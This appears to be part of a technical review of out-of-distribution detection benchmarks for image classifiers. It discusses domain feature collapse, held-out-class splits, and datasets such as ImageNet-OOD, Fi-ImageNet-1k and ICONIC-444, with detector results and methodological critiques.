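Images from other datasets were sometimes harder to detect than images from held-out classes. On colon tissue, ReAct had an FPR95 of 61.2% for the other datasets and 39.0% for held-out tissue classes. On satellite images, MSP had an FPR95 of 49.8% for the other datasets and 41.3% for held-out kinds of land use.

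When the ID data are colon tissue, MSP's FPR95 averages 53% over all eight foreign datasets, ranging from 3.3% on chest X-rays to 96.1% on Textures. The paper's headline example gives this average as the FPR95 for detecting MNIST digits with a classifier of medical images, but the figure for MNIST alone was 38.2%.

These results don't show a complete loss of domain information. On colon tissue, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 70.7% for foreign images, but Mahalanobis had 12.5% with the same classifiers. Good detection proves that the features contain domain information, but a detector may do poorly only because it doesn't use that information. The *Domain Feature Collapse* paper acknowledges this, and also that full compression may not happen in practice.

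Its best evidence comes from training DINOv2 further on each of 11 single-domain datasets. With a nearest-neighbour score, the network then got better at detecting held-out classes (FPR95 fell from 79.7% to 61.9%) but worse at detecting images from other datasets (FPR95 rose from 0.9% to 25.4%). The experiment doesn't show whether detection of other datasets would have worsened less with more varied training images. Such failures can still occur with varied training images, since MSP did poorly on flat-colour images with a CIFAR-100 classifier.

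### A weaker and more measurable version

*Beyond the Class Subspace* replaces the claim of zero information with a geometric one. It argues that training on a single domain compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes. Images from other domains may still differ from ID images in the remaining directions, but most scores give those directions little weight. The paper calls this domain-sensitivity collapse.

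They measure it with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary:

r = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i. Features that vary equally in five directions, and in no others, have an effective rank of 5. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue its effective rank was only 5.2.

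The paper also derives a limit on how much a nearest-neighbour score can differ between ID and foreign images. The gap between the two distributions of scores is at most about

ε + 4τ²,

where ε is the difference between ID and foreign images in the class directions and τ² limits how far features extend outside them. When both numbers are small, the detector can't separate the two sets.

The derivation requires τ² to be small for the foreign images as well. But Yang, Kar and colleagues found that foreign images extended further outside the class directions than ID images in 38 of 40 ordinary training runs. A useful signal therefore often remains outside the class directions, and detectors that give more weight to that part of the feature space can use it. Averaged over eight datasets, FPR95 on foreign images was 25.6% for Mahalanobis and 26.4% for ViM, compared with 51.3% for MSP.

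The degree of collapse is also a poor predictor of which datasets have high error rates. Rock, which the paper classes as mild because its effective rank is about 62 times the number of classes, had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 46.5%, while kidney tissue, classed as severe, had 3.7%.

### Proposed remedies

*Domain Feature Collapse* proposes a filter that checks an image's type before the ordinary detector sees it:

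1. Compute frozen DINOv2 features for every training image.
2. For each image, find the distance to its 50th nearest training image. Set a threshold that 99% of the training images pass.
3. Flag any new image whose distance is above the threshold.
4. Give the remaining images to an ordinary detector that uses the trained classifier.

With nearest neighbours as the second detector, the filter reduced FPR95 on foreign images from 25.8% to 2.5% and hardly changed the result on held-out classes. The filter requires a second network, and it will wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary images whatever the second detector does. Unusual training images can also weaken it by raising the threshold. The Rock dataset includes what seems to be a marble kitchen countertop, and FPR95 on that dataset was still 52.5% with the filter. Lowering the threshold so that 98% of training images passed reduced FPR95 to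 27.9%.

The second remedy, Teacher-Guided Training, needs its extra network, a DINOv2 teacher, only during training. The method takes the teacher's features, removes the directions that separate the class averages, and trains the classifier to predict what is left as well as the labels. With a ResNet-50, Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% on foreign images and from 70.1% to 59.1% on held-out classes. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 network, FPR95 on foreign images fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The authors suggest that the teacher added little because both networks started from the same training.

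For label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell suggest adding a small number of labelled examples, but they leave open how many would be enough.

### What this means for tests on separate datasets

A label-blind detector can score almost 100% on a separate-dataset benchmark because the OOD images differ from the training images in subject and style. The benchmark then overstates how well the detector recognises new classes. It can also understate this ability, since a classifier that has lost its domain features can score badly on the same images and still be fairly good at recognising new classes.

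A detector's score on a benchmark built from separate datasets is still informative when the aim is to catch images of a kind the classifier was not meant to handle, such as chest X-rays sent to a colon-tissue classifier by mistake.

On Domain Bench, the frozen DINOv2 detector had the best AUROC in the table on other datasets and the worst on held-out classes. Its two results average about 82%, and MSP's average about 83%. A benchmark that reported only those averages would make the two detectors look almost equal, although DINOv2 nearly always detects an image from another dataset and MSP is much better at detecting a new class.

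## Holding out classes from a single dataset

A benchmark can avoid most differences between datasets by taking its known and new classes from a single dataset. A detector can score much lower on such a benchmark. With SimCLR features and a nearest-neighbour score, Yang, Yu and Desell got an AUROC of 99.7% when separating faces from CIFAR-10 images, but 52.0%, close to chance, when the new images were faces with held-out expressions. They found the same pattern with cars and food.

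| ID data | OOD: CIFAR-10 | OOD: CIFAR-100 | OOD: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, by expression | 99.7% | 99.7% | 52.0% |
| Cars, by model | 98.1% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Food, by dish | 99.8% | 99.4% | 61.1% |

The two kinds of test may have used different ID sets. The networks in the last column were trained on about three-quarters of the classes, and the paper doesn't state whether the CIFAR tests used the same reduced sets or all the classes. One or two extra expressions could hardly explain a gap of nearly 48 points, though, because a face looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 image whatever its expression. The gap also doesn't measure non-label cues alone, since frogs and trucks differ from a smiling face more than other expressions do, in class as well as in appearance.

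### The procedure

1. Choose some classes of a labelled dataset at random and hold them out.
2. Remove every image of those classes from the training set, and train the network on the rest.
3. Take the test images of the remaining classes as ID data and those of the held-out classes as OOD data.
4. Compute the AUROC.
5. Repeat with new random splits, training a new network each time, and report the average and the spread.

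Yang, Yu and Desell hold out 25% of the classes, using three random seeds, and call the images from those classes adjacent OOD data. For Stanford Cars, which has 196 narrow classes such as the 2012 BMW M3 coupe, they train on 147 classes and hold out 49.

The in-distribution and out-of-distribution images now share a source, a file format and a resizing method, so a detector that recognises only the source of an image would score 50%. Wang and colleagues give some direct evidence that a network responds similarly to the textures of held-out images and ordinary test images. They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. Images from the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as ordinary test images in the early blocks and differed only in the later ones. House numbers from SVHN already differed in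 the early blocks.

Other cues unrelated to the label remain, because some classes are often photographed in particular settings. Ahmed and Courville noticed that ringneck snakes are small, so photographers usually hold them in their hands, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag a held-out ringneck snake because of the fingers in the photo.

The amount of shared content also depends on the dataset. Yang, Yu and Desell describe adjacent OOD data as overlapping with ID data as much as possible, far more than in near-OOD pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is plausible for faces, where the same person may appear with two expressions, but less convincing for CIFAR-10, where a random split can hold out aeroplanes and leave mostly animals.

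The split also does not guarantee that the network never saw a held-out class. Some training images in Food-101 are mislabeled, so images of a held-out dish can stay in the training set under another dish's name. Yang, Yu and Desell think this has little effect.

### Held-out classes before 2025

Researchers had held out classes for years before Yang, Yu and Desell presented adjacent OOD detection as a new task. In 2019, Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out classes as the default test for object recognition, and they credited two earlier papers. They hold out one class at a time, so CIFAR-10 needs ten rounds of training.

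MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 was 34.9%, against about 10% for a random ranking, but it varied widely with the held-out class. It was 49.1% for deer and only 14.1% for automobiles, probably because the network was still trained on trucks and confidently classified the automobiles as trucks.

Many applications need finer distinctions than deer against trucks, so they also made five small tests from related ImageNet classes:

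| Subset | Classes | Random ranking | MSP, average precision | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 88.2% |

MSP barely beat a random ranking on spiders. It did worse than random on one species, *Argiope aurantia*, at 13.0%, so the classifier tended to assign higher confidence to this unknown spider than to the known ones.

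The neighbouring field of open-set recognition, which asks a classifier to reject new classes while sorting the known ones, also splits single datasets. Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on separate datasets and on held-out classes, and the gap between the two scores varied widely. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP averaged 93.4% on six separate datasets and reached 91.8% on held-out CIFAR-10 classes. On networks trained with Outlier Exposure, SEM, the detector that subtracts a style score, averaged 97.2% on the separate datasets but 30.2% on the held-out classes, far below chance.

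### Grading the new classes by similarity

A random split mixes easy and hard cases. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced, sorts them instead. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, it puts new classes into an "Easy" or a "Hard" set by their semantic similarity to the training classes. Wang and colleagues report these AUROCs for the largest logit of a ResNet-50:

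| Dataset | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.6% |

The hard classes cost between 5 and 12 points. A benchmark that reports a single average over random splits would hide this.

The bird test splits one dataset of 200 classes, while the ImageNet test trains on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and takes its new classes from the larger ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet test therefore doesn't require training a new classifier, but both its easy and hard sets have the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

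*Open-Set Recognition* also found a strong correlation between how well a network classifies known classes and how well it detects new ones. The *Unified Survey* explains that this surprised people because a stronger classifier might be expected to overfit to its training classes. Ahmed and Courville had warned against relying on accuracy. When they masked the centre of CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3% and average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That fall is smaller than the variation between runs, so it's weak evidence against the correlation.

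Noda and colleagues also chose the split deliberately for their 2025 benchmark, ImageNet-X, placing closely related classes on opposite sides. The new classes are therefore more similar to the known ones than those in the usual separate datasets are, and they also come from the same source. Both differences contribute to the 16 points that MCM lost on ImageNet-X compared with those datasets.

### The adjacent OOD results in full

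Yang, Yu and Desell compared four kinds of detector on the three datasets:

- MSP on a ResNet-50 trained with labels.
- Distance scores on ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, either with SimCLR or by predicting how far an image has been rotated. One score uses the nearest neighbours. The other, SSD, uses the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the training features.
- A diffusion model that fills in the hidden squares of a checkerboard mask. The detector flags an image if the filled-in version differs too much from the original, either in its pixels or by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity.
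- CLIPN, a version of CLIP that also learns to say when an image does *not* match a name. It received no training on the three datasets, and has three scoring rules.

The table gives AUROC on the held-out classes.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, SSD | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
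| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Rotation, SSD | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Diffusion, pixel error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, "compete to win" | 47.0% | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Apart from SimCLR on food, every detector trained without labels scored within about six points of chance. Labels even gave SimCLR and rotation training a slight advantage, because the best stage of each was chosen using a nearest-neighbour classifier that relies on labels.

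Labels help, but not enough to make a good detector. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, and MSP's was between 81% and 89%, which is too high to rely on in a safety-critical system.

These figures probably understate what training with labels can do. On SSB's version of Stanford Cars, the largest logit scored 94.0% on the easy classes and 82.2% on the hard ones. Yang, Yu and Desell shrank every photograph to 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves little detail in a badge or a headlight, so image size may explain part of the difference.

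The comparison also changes both the use of labels in training and the detection score. MSP uses the output of a network trained with labels, while the SimCLR detectors measure distances between features. Running nearest neighbours on the features of the network trained with labels would have isolated the effect of the labels.

SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached 77.6% on held-out classes from CIFAR-10, against 85.3% for MSP, and 68.8% on those from CIFAR-100, against 78.3%. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that these classes look less alike, and that SimCLR is better at learning the features that distinguish them. This fits the label blindness theorem, which applies only when the training task is independent of the labels. A poor result on faces is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will do on another dataset.

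How well rotation prediction works depends heavily on the setting. As the only training task, it left detectors near chance on faces, cars and food. When Ahmed and Courville added it to ordinary training with labels, MSP's average precision rose from 34.9% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10, but by less than two points on their five fine-grained subsets.

### When pretraining already includes the new classes

CLIPN beat the labelled classifier on cars and food without training on either dataset. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to its earlier training on CC3M, a collection of captioned images. Many CC3M captions give the make and model of a car, and the collection includes pictures labelled "pizza" and "donut" that closely resemble those in the food dataset. So CLIPN had probably already trained on images of the held-out cars, even though their names were left off the list it received for the test.

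The same explanation fits the results on facial expressions, where CLIPN's "agree to differ" rule, the best detector on cars and food, scored 44.2%. CC3M images captioned "angry" often show no face, and one shows a fist.

The evidence for this is a few sample images. The paper doesn't count how often each held-out class appears in the captions, or check whether the frequent classes are easier to detect. CC3M is also only part of the model's training data, since CLIPN starts from a CLIP model already trained on a much larger collection. Expressions may be harder for CLIP than cars are, whatever the captions contain.

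Such exposure changes what a held-out test measures. Suppose a pretrained model can name 1,000 types of car, and the user lists 147 of them. If the model flags one of the others, it has recognised the car and found no match on the list. This is useful for keeping known cars out of a system, but the test doesn't measure how the model will handle a car that goes on sale next year.

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-X, because the detectors kept whatever CLIP had learned about the 500 new classes in pretraining. A cleaner test would use classes that first appeared after the pretraining data was collected. Failing that, researchers could report results separately for classes that are common in the captions and classes that are rare.

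### Are some held-out classes impossible to detect?

A low score on held-out classes could reflect a flaw in the benchmark rather than the detector if the training labels gave the network no reason to learn the difference between those classes and the ones it was trained on. Long, Zhang and colleagues try to define when this happens in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*.

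Let μᵢ be the average input of class i, for classes 1 to k. The semantic difference space contains every direction that you can build from the differences between class averages:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}.

They call the directions at right angles to S the covariate space. For a linear classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. All the class averages have the same value in any covariate direction, so that direction doesn't help to predict the label.
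2. Training with weight decay shrinks the classifier's weights in that direction, and the classification loss has no reason to keep them. They go to zero.
3. The classifier's output therefore depends only on an input's position in S. If a new class differs from a known one only in covariate directions, the classifier's outputs for the two are the same.

Suppose we describe an animal by two numbers, one for its shape and one for its coat. Dogs average (−2, 1) and cats (2, 1). The difference is (−4, 0), so only shape lies in S. A new breed of dog at (−2, 5) has a very unusual coat but produces the same outputs as an average dog. A fox at (0, 1) differs in shape, so a detector could flag it. If the training labels had separated dogs into two breeds at (−2, 1) and (−2, −3), coat would also lie in S, and a detector could flag the new breed too.

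The proof needs strong assumptions, including classes with normal distributions of equal spread. It also covers only detectors that use the classifier's output. In a test on artificial data, Long and colleagues left out detectors that work on features, because the features there were the raw inputs and would have revealed the answer.

Their experiment on dog breeds is more convincing. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell 100 breeds apart. They trained another on photographs of the same breeds, all labeled "dog", along with 99 other kinds of object. They then tested how well each model could separate the 100 familiar breeds from 26 new ones.

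| Detector | Trained with one "dog" class | Trained with 100 breed classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| GradNorm | 50.1% | 58.9% |

All 15 detectors scored between 50% and 53% with the single dog class. The scoring rule is the same in both columns, so comparing them isolates the effect of training better than comparing MSP with SimCLR does. The comparison is still imperfect because the second network trained only on dogs.

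Whether 50% counts as a failure here depends on what the detector should flag. A new-class detector attached to the first network should accept a new breed because it is still a dog, so a benchmark that labels the breed OOD would be wrong. Long and colleagues make the same point about CIFAR-10, which has only one dog class.

The objection applies less to the adjacent OOD tests. When surprise is held out, the network still has to tell happy faces from angry and sad ones, so it has to use features of the mouth and eyebrows. MSP's 70.8% confirms that training on labels for the other expressions helps to some extent in detecting the held-out one. The random splits also keep the training and held-out classes at the same level of detail, such as car models in both.

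### The limits of the theory, and a probe

Deep networks respond to some things that their labels leave out. Long and colleagues trained networks to name 300 kinds of object in five visual styles, then showed them the same objects in a sixth style. Style is unrelated to the label, so by the strict theory the detectors should have scored about 50%. MSP scored 53.0% when the new style was clip art, but 80.4% when it was quick line drawings. The network classified 61.7% of the clip art correctly and only 14.5% of the drawings.

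They explain this by saying that the drawings differ from the training images within the semantic difference space. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every change that a detector responds to counts as part of the space, no result could contradict the theory.

They also propose a practical measure, the OOD separability probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's features to separate ID from OOD images. It is fitted on half of the OOD set and an equal number of ID images. Its AUROC estimates how much of the difference between ID and OOD images the features capture. A low AUROC suggests that the task may be impossible for that network, while a high AUROC alongside a poor detection score suggests that detectors are not using information available in the features.

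| OOD data, with ImageNet-1k as ID | Best of ten detectors | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| NINCO | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB-hard | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs of known classes | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-V2, newer photographs of known classes | 58.9% | 66.5% |

SSB-hard has the largest gap, nearly 20 points, and Long and colleagues conclude that it deserves more research. Balachandran's finding that detectors often fail to use all the useful information in the features supports this conclusion.

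The last two rows contain no new classes, yet the probe separated the corrupted photographs almost perfectly. Because it is trained on OOD examples, it can use any difference between them and the in-distribution images, including blur, noise and how the pictures were collected. Its 96.8% on SSB-hard may therefore depend partly on the same cues. Holding out classes from a single dataset removes most of these cues, so a high value there is better evidence that the features contain information about the class.

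### Unlucky splits

A random split can be unusually easy or hard, because holding out a quarter of ten classes removes only two or three. The single-class results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the task is hard when automobiles are held out and trucks are kept. It is easier when both are held out, because no similar class remains for the network to confuse them with.

In the adjacent OOD experiments, SimCLR's result on CIFAR-10 was 77.6% ± 8.0. If 8.0 is the standard deviation over three runs, the standard error of the average is about 8.0/√3 ≈ 4.6 points. SimCLR trails MSP by 7.7 points, and MSP's result varied by 5.9, so three splits don't firmly establish which is better. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the spreads were only 1.7 and 0.9.

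Researchers can easily reduce this problem by running every detector on the same splits and reporting the difference between detectors on each split. When a dataset has few classes, they could also run every possible split, since there are only 45 ways to hold out two of ten classes and 21 ways to hold out two of seven expressions.

A fixed split such as ImageNet-X makes papers easier to compare, but Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on one. If photos of ringneck snakes and race cars fall on the OOD side, a detector that reacts to the hands and race tracks in those photos will get an inflated score in every paper that uses the benchmark.

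### The cost of losing training classes

Each split needs its own network, which learns from fewer distinctions between classes. In the linear theory, the semantic difference space for k classes has at most k − 1 dimensions, so five expressions give at most four. Long and colleagues saw a related effect on ImageNet, where the best detection scores fell on every OOD dataset when they merged each class with the classes most closely related to it.

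Holding out a class can also make the remaining classification task easier. In Ahmed and Courville's experiments, CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher with cats held out (97.1%) than with horses held out (95.6%), probably because the network could no longer mistake cats for dogs.

A held-out-class experiment evaluates a training recipe. A developer who is happy with the result will usually retrain on all the classes before putting the network into use. The final network is then different from the one tested, and no held-out classes remain for testing it.

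## Collecting new-class images that match the known ones

To test the exact classifier they plan to use, developers need images that look as if they came from its training set but show classes it wasn't trained on. For ImageNet-1k, researchers have looked for such images in the larger collection that contains it and among its own mislabelled images. Others have photographed known and new objects with the same machine, sorted a large pool of images by difficulty or similarity, or generated new images.

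### Drawing on the parent collection

The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k are a subset of ImageNet-21k, and the same collection procedure produced both. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from the remaining classes:

1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet, reading each known class as broadly as the others allow.
2. Remove everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. Together with the first step, this left 5,074 candidates.
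3. Keep only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The microwave's sisters include the food processor and the coffee maker. This left 2,874 candidates.
4. Look at example images of each sister class beside its known relatives, and keep the classes that a person can tell apart. This took 13,831 comparisons, whereas checking every candidate against every known class would have taken about five million.
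5. Draw 50 random images from each chosen class and remove any that seem mislabelled.

The result was 31,807 images in 637 classes. Choosing the classes took 20 hours and the final review took six, so this method produces a large test set with little labor. But if one person did the review, each image got about 0.7 seconds, which is enough to notice an obvious mistake but perhaps not a known object in the background. The sister-class shortcut can also miss related pairs of classes that are far apart in WordNet. Yang and colleagues give the example of the Aqualung, a breathing apparatus that nearly always appears on a scuba diver, a known class.

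Removing all organisms avoids disputed labels but creates a new difference between the two sides. About 400 of ImageNet-1k's classes are animals, and ImageNet-OOD has none. Imagine a detector that gives every animal a low OOD score and everything else the same higher score. It would rank the 40% of ID images that show animals correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

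The detector would also accept every new kind of animal it was shown in use. Researchers could check for this by reporting the AUROC separately for ID images without animals.

Krumpl and colleagues warn that pretraining on ImageNet-21k can inflate scores on ImageNet-OOD, as it may on SSB-hard. For each classifier, the table gives the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found among 21 detectors.

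| Classifier | Training before ImageNet-1k | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| DINOv2-g | Large image collection, no labels | 29.3% | 40.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | Large image collection, no labels | 18.1% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised, then ImageNet-21k labels | 16.9% | 18.8% |

EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B are almost level on NINCO, but EVA02-L has half DINOv3-7B's error rate on ImageNet-OOD, as we would expect if EVA02-L had already learned the "new" classes. Comparing ViT-B/16 with DINOv2-g gives much weaker support for this explanation, because ViT-B/16's lead is only slightly larger on ImageNet-OOD (7.2 points) than on NINCO (5.1 points).

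### Using ImageNet's own mistakes

Rozumnyi and colleagues took the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k from the ImageNet-1k validation set. Fi-ImageNet-1k builds on ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. ReImageNet's annotators left 2,597 of them without a class, marking each as uncertain or as showing no ImageNet-1k class.

Two reviewers first judged independently whether each image was OOD, ID or ambiguous, and they had to give a specific name for the object to call it OOD. They saw a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and example pictures of easily confused classes. If they agreed, their verdict was final. If not, a third reviewer joined them to discuss the image, which counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

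| ReImageNet's mark | Images | New class | Known class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 accepted images cover 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but ImageNet had labelled it an electric ray. Another shows a cloudy sky labelled "wool". The ID test images are the 48,365 validation images that are neither in the new set nor ambiguous.

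This benchmark matches its ID data in source more closely than any other ImageNet benchmark in this section. It is small because the number of mistakes in the validation set limits how many images the method can supply. With 655 images, an FPR95 of 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. This is precise enough to show that the test is hard, but not to rank the best detectors, which often differ by less than three points.

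### Two lowest error rates

The paper's abstract says that no combination of classifier and detector has an FPR95 below 51%. However, none of the 30 classifiers tested does better than 64.4%, the best result for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k. DINOv3-7B reaches 64.4% with a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and EVA02-L follows at 65.0%.

The 51% comes from SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, with the NegLabel score. If A is the image's total similarity to the known names and B its total similarity to NegLabel's extra names, the score is

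s(x) = A / (A + B).

Each name contributes exp(c/0.01), where c is the cosine similarity between image and name, so small differences in similarity can change the score a lot. For example, suppose a photograph of a tayra, a relative of the weasel, has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel", 0.32 to "tayra", and much less to every other name. The score is close to 1 if "tayra" isn't on the list, and the detector accepts the image, but adding "tayra" lowers the score to 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

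| Extra names given to SigLIP2-g | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet names far from the known classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names of similar classes, written by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| Both lists | 51.2% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% |

Both figures in the paper are therefore right, but they describe different kinds of system. The 51% is only the best result among the methods tried, and a better list of names could lower it. In the last row, the model separates most of these images when given the right names, although no deployed detector would have those names in advance.

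GPT-5.4 wrote the extra names that some detectors use, and it also described the images for the reviewers who decided which ones had a clear new-class label. The test may therefore favour classes that GPT-5.4 can name, which could help those detectors. The reviewers' other evidence should limit this effect.

### Hard images or a matched source?

ImageNet's creators had people check whether each candidate photograph showed its intended class. All 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k passed that check, so the set contains only new-class images that people mistook for a known class. Detectors may do badly on it because the images come from the same source as the known-class images, which removes a shortcut, or because they are unusually easy to mistake for known classes.

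ImageNet-OOD's images were collected by a similar procedure but without this selection, so it allows a rough comparison. FPR95 is higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-OOD by 16 points for ResNet-50, 26 points for DINOv3-7B and 46 points for EVA02-L. A similar source alone doesn't produce such high error rates, so the selection seems to matter a great deal. The size of its effect is uncertain because animals make up 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k and EVA02-L's earlier training probably lowers its error rate on ImageNet-OOD.

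New-class images can be hard to detect even when they don't show a close relative of a known class. The cloudy sky, for example, isn't a kind of wool, but it looked enough like wool that a person accepted it as wool. Rozumnyi and colleagues also split their set into images that show a close relative of the original label and images that don't. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the MCM detector accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the others.

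The training set may contain the same mistakes. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and at that rate the 1.28 million training images would include about 17,000 more. A classifier may have learned from some of these that a Denison barb is an electric ray, and would therefore accept the fish in the test. This resembles the fault that Balachandran found, where a class labelled OOD was still in the training data. Mistakes in the training set can't fully explain the results, because vision-language models with no special training on ImageNet also did badly.

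Because every image has a verified name, researchers could test the effect of source by collecting ordinary photographs of the same 522 classes from another website and running the same detectors on them. If FPR95 stayed near 65%, the classes themselves would be hard to detect as new. If it dropped sharply, researchers would still need to determine whether the new source or the less deceptive photographs caused the drop.

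### Photographing everything with one machine

Researchers can never be fully sure how web photographs were taken and processed. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues took all the pictures themselves with a prototype industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera, which photographs them against a blue light. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of foods and 57 of other materials such as glass and stones.

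The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Known classes | Near-OOD classes |
|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 63 |

The near-OOD images show the foods that aren't known classes in that task. Every task also uses the same far-OOD images of 51 non-food materials. An "extreme" set contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and a synthetic set imitates faults such as camera failure. The benchmark still splits one dataset into known and new classes, but the split removes nothing from training that the application needs. For example, a machine that sorts almonds has to recognise seven kinds of almond product and reject everything else.

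The next table shows results averaged over all four tasks and two small networks trained from scratch. FPR99 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 99% of ID images. Krumpl and colleagues recommend this stricter measure because a food company can't afford to throw away 5% of its good products.

| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Near, FPR99 | Far, FPR95 | Extreme, FPR95 | Synthetic, FPR95 |
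|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

GRAM, the best of the 22 detectors, caught practically all the photographs from other datasets (the extreme set) but accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar foods. A benchmark that used only the extreme set would have made it look nearly perfect. MSP accepted more than half of the extreme images, although they look nothing like food on a blue background. GRAM also made some mistakes that are hard to excuse, accepting 90.6% of the wood pellets and 57.6% of the cigarette butts on the Almond task with a ResNet-18.

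The ranking of detectors can depend on pretraining. On the Almond task, ViM accepted 84.1% of near-OOD images with a small ConvNeXt network trained from scratch and 30.7% with the same network pretrained on ImageNet. GRAM accepted 35.0% and 36.7%, respectively.

### What the machine doesn't control

Krumpl and colleagues recorded one class at a time, which prevents contamination but means that changes in lighting could coincide with changes of class. To look for such cues, they covered the almonds with plain blue and trained a ResNet-18 on the remaining background. Its accuracy was 18.8% on all three versions of the test set, the same as a network that always predicts one class. The background therefore seems not to help distinguish the almond classes, and a similar test on wheat gave a similar result.

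This doesn't rule out cues in the objects themselves, such as differences in brightness or sharpness between recording sessions. The original picture size may also be a cue. The machine's software crops each class to between 256 and 1,024 pixels a side, depending on how big the objects can get, and the experimenters then resize every picture to 256 pixels, so large objects are shrunk more than small ones. This is a particular concern for GRAM, which responded strongly to resizing artefacts in Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiment. Reporting GRAM's results separately for near-OOD classes with the same crop size as the known ones would show whether the resizing affects them.

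The far-OOD set has a more obvious cue. The camera settings suit food, so glass and other shiny materials can come out overexposed. Krumpl and colleagues consider this realistic because a real sorting machine would photograph glass the same way. That is a fair defence if the aim is to keep glass out of food, but the overexposure makes the far-OOD results weaker evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

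The labels are unusually clean. In a check of 63,936 images, independent inspectors found unexpected objects in only 25. Collecting the images requires buying the products in bulk, operating the machine and cleaning the data. The results also may not carry over to photographs of ordinary scenes.

### Sorting new classes by difficulty

Researchers can also build a test set by picking, from a large pool, the images that a classifier handles poorly. One such set, ImageNet-O, consists of images that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to known classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it using MSP. ResNet-50 came last, so the set had measured that network's particular weaknesses.

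Their own benchmark, C-OOD, measures difficulty separately for each combination of classifier and confidence score:

1. Take ImageNet-21k and remove the known classes, broader and narrower classes, duplicates, and parts or wholes of known objects. "Pool table" has to go because "pool ball" is a known class.
2. Choose 200 images from each remaining class, using 150 to measure difficulty and 50 for testing.
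3. Average the classifier's confidence over the 150 images. The higher the average, the harder the class is to detect.
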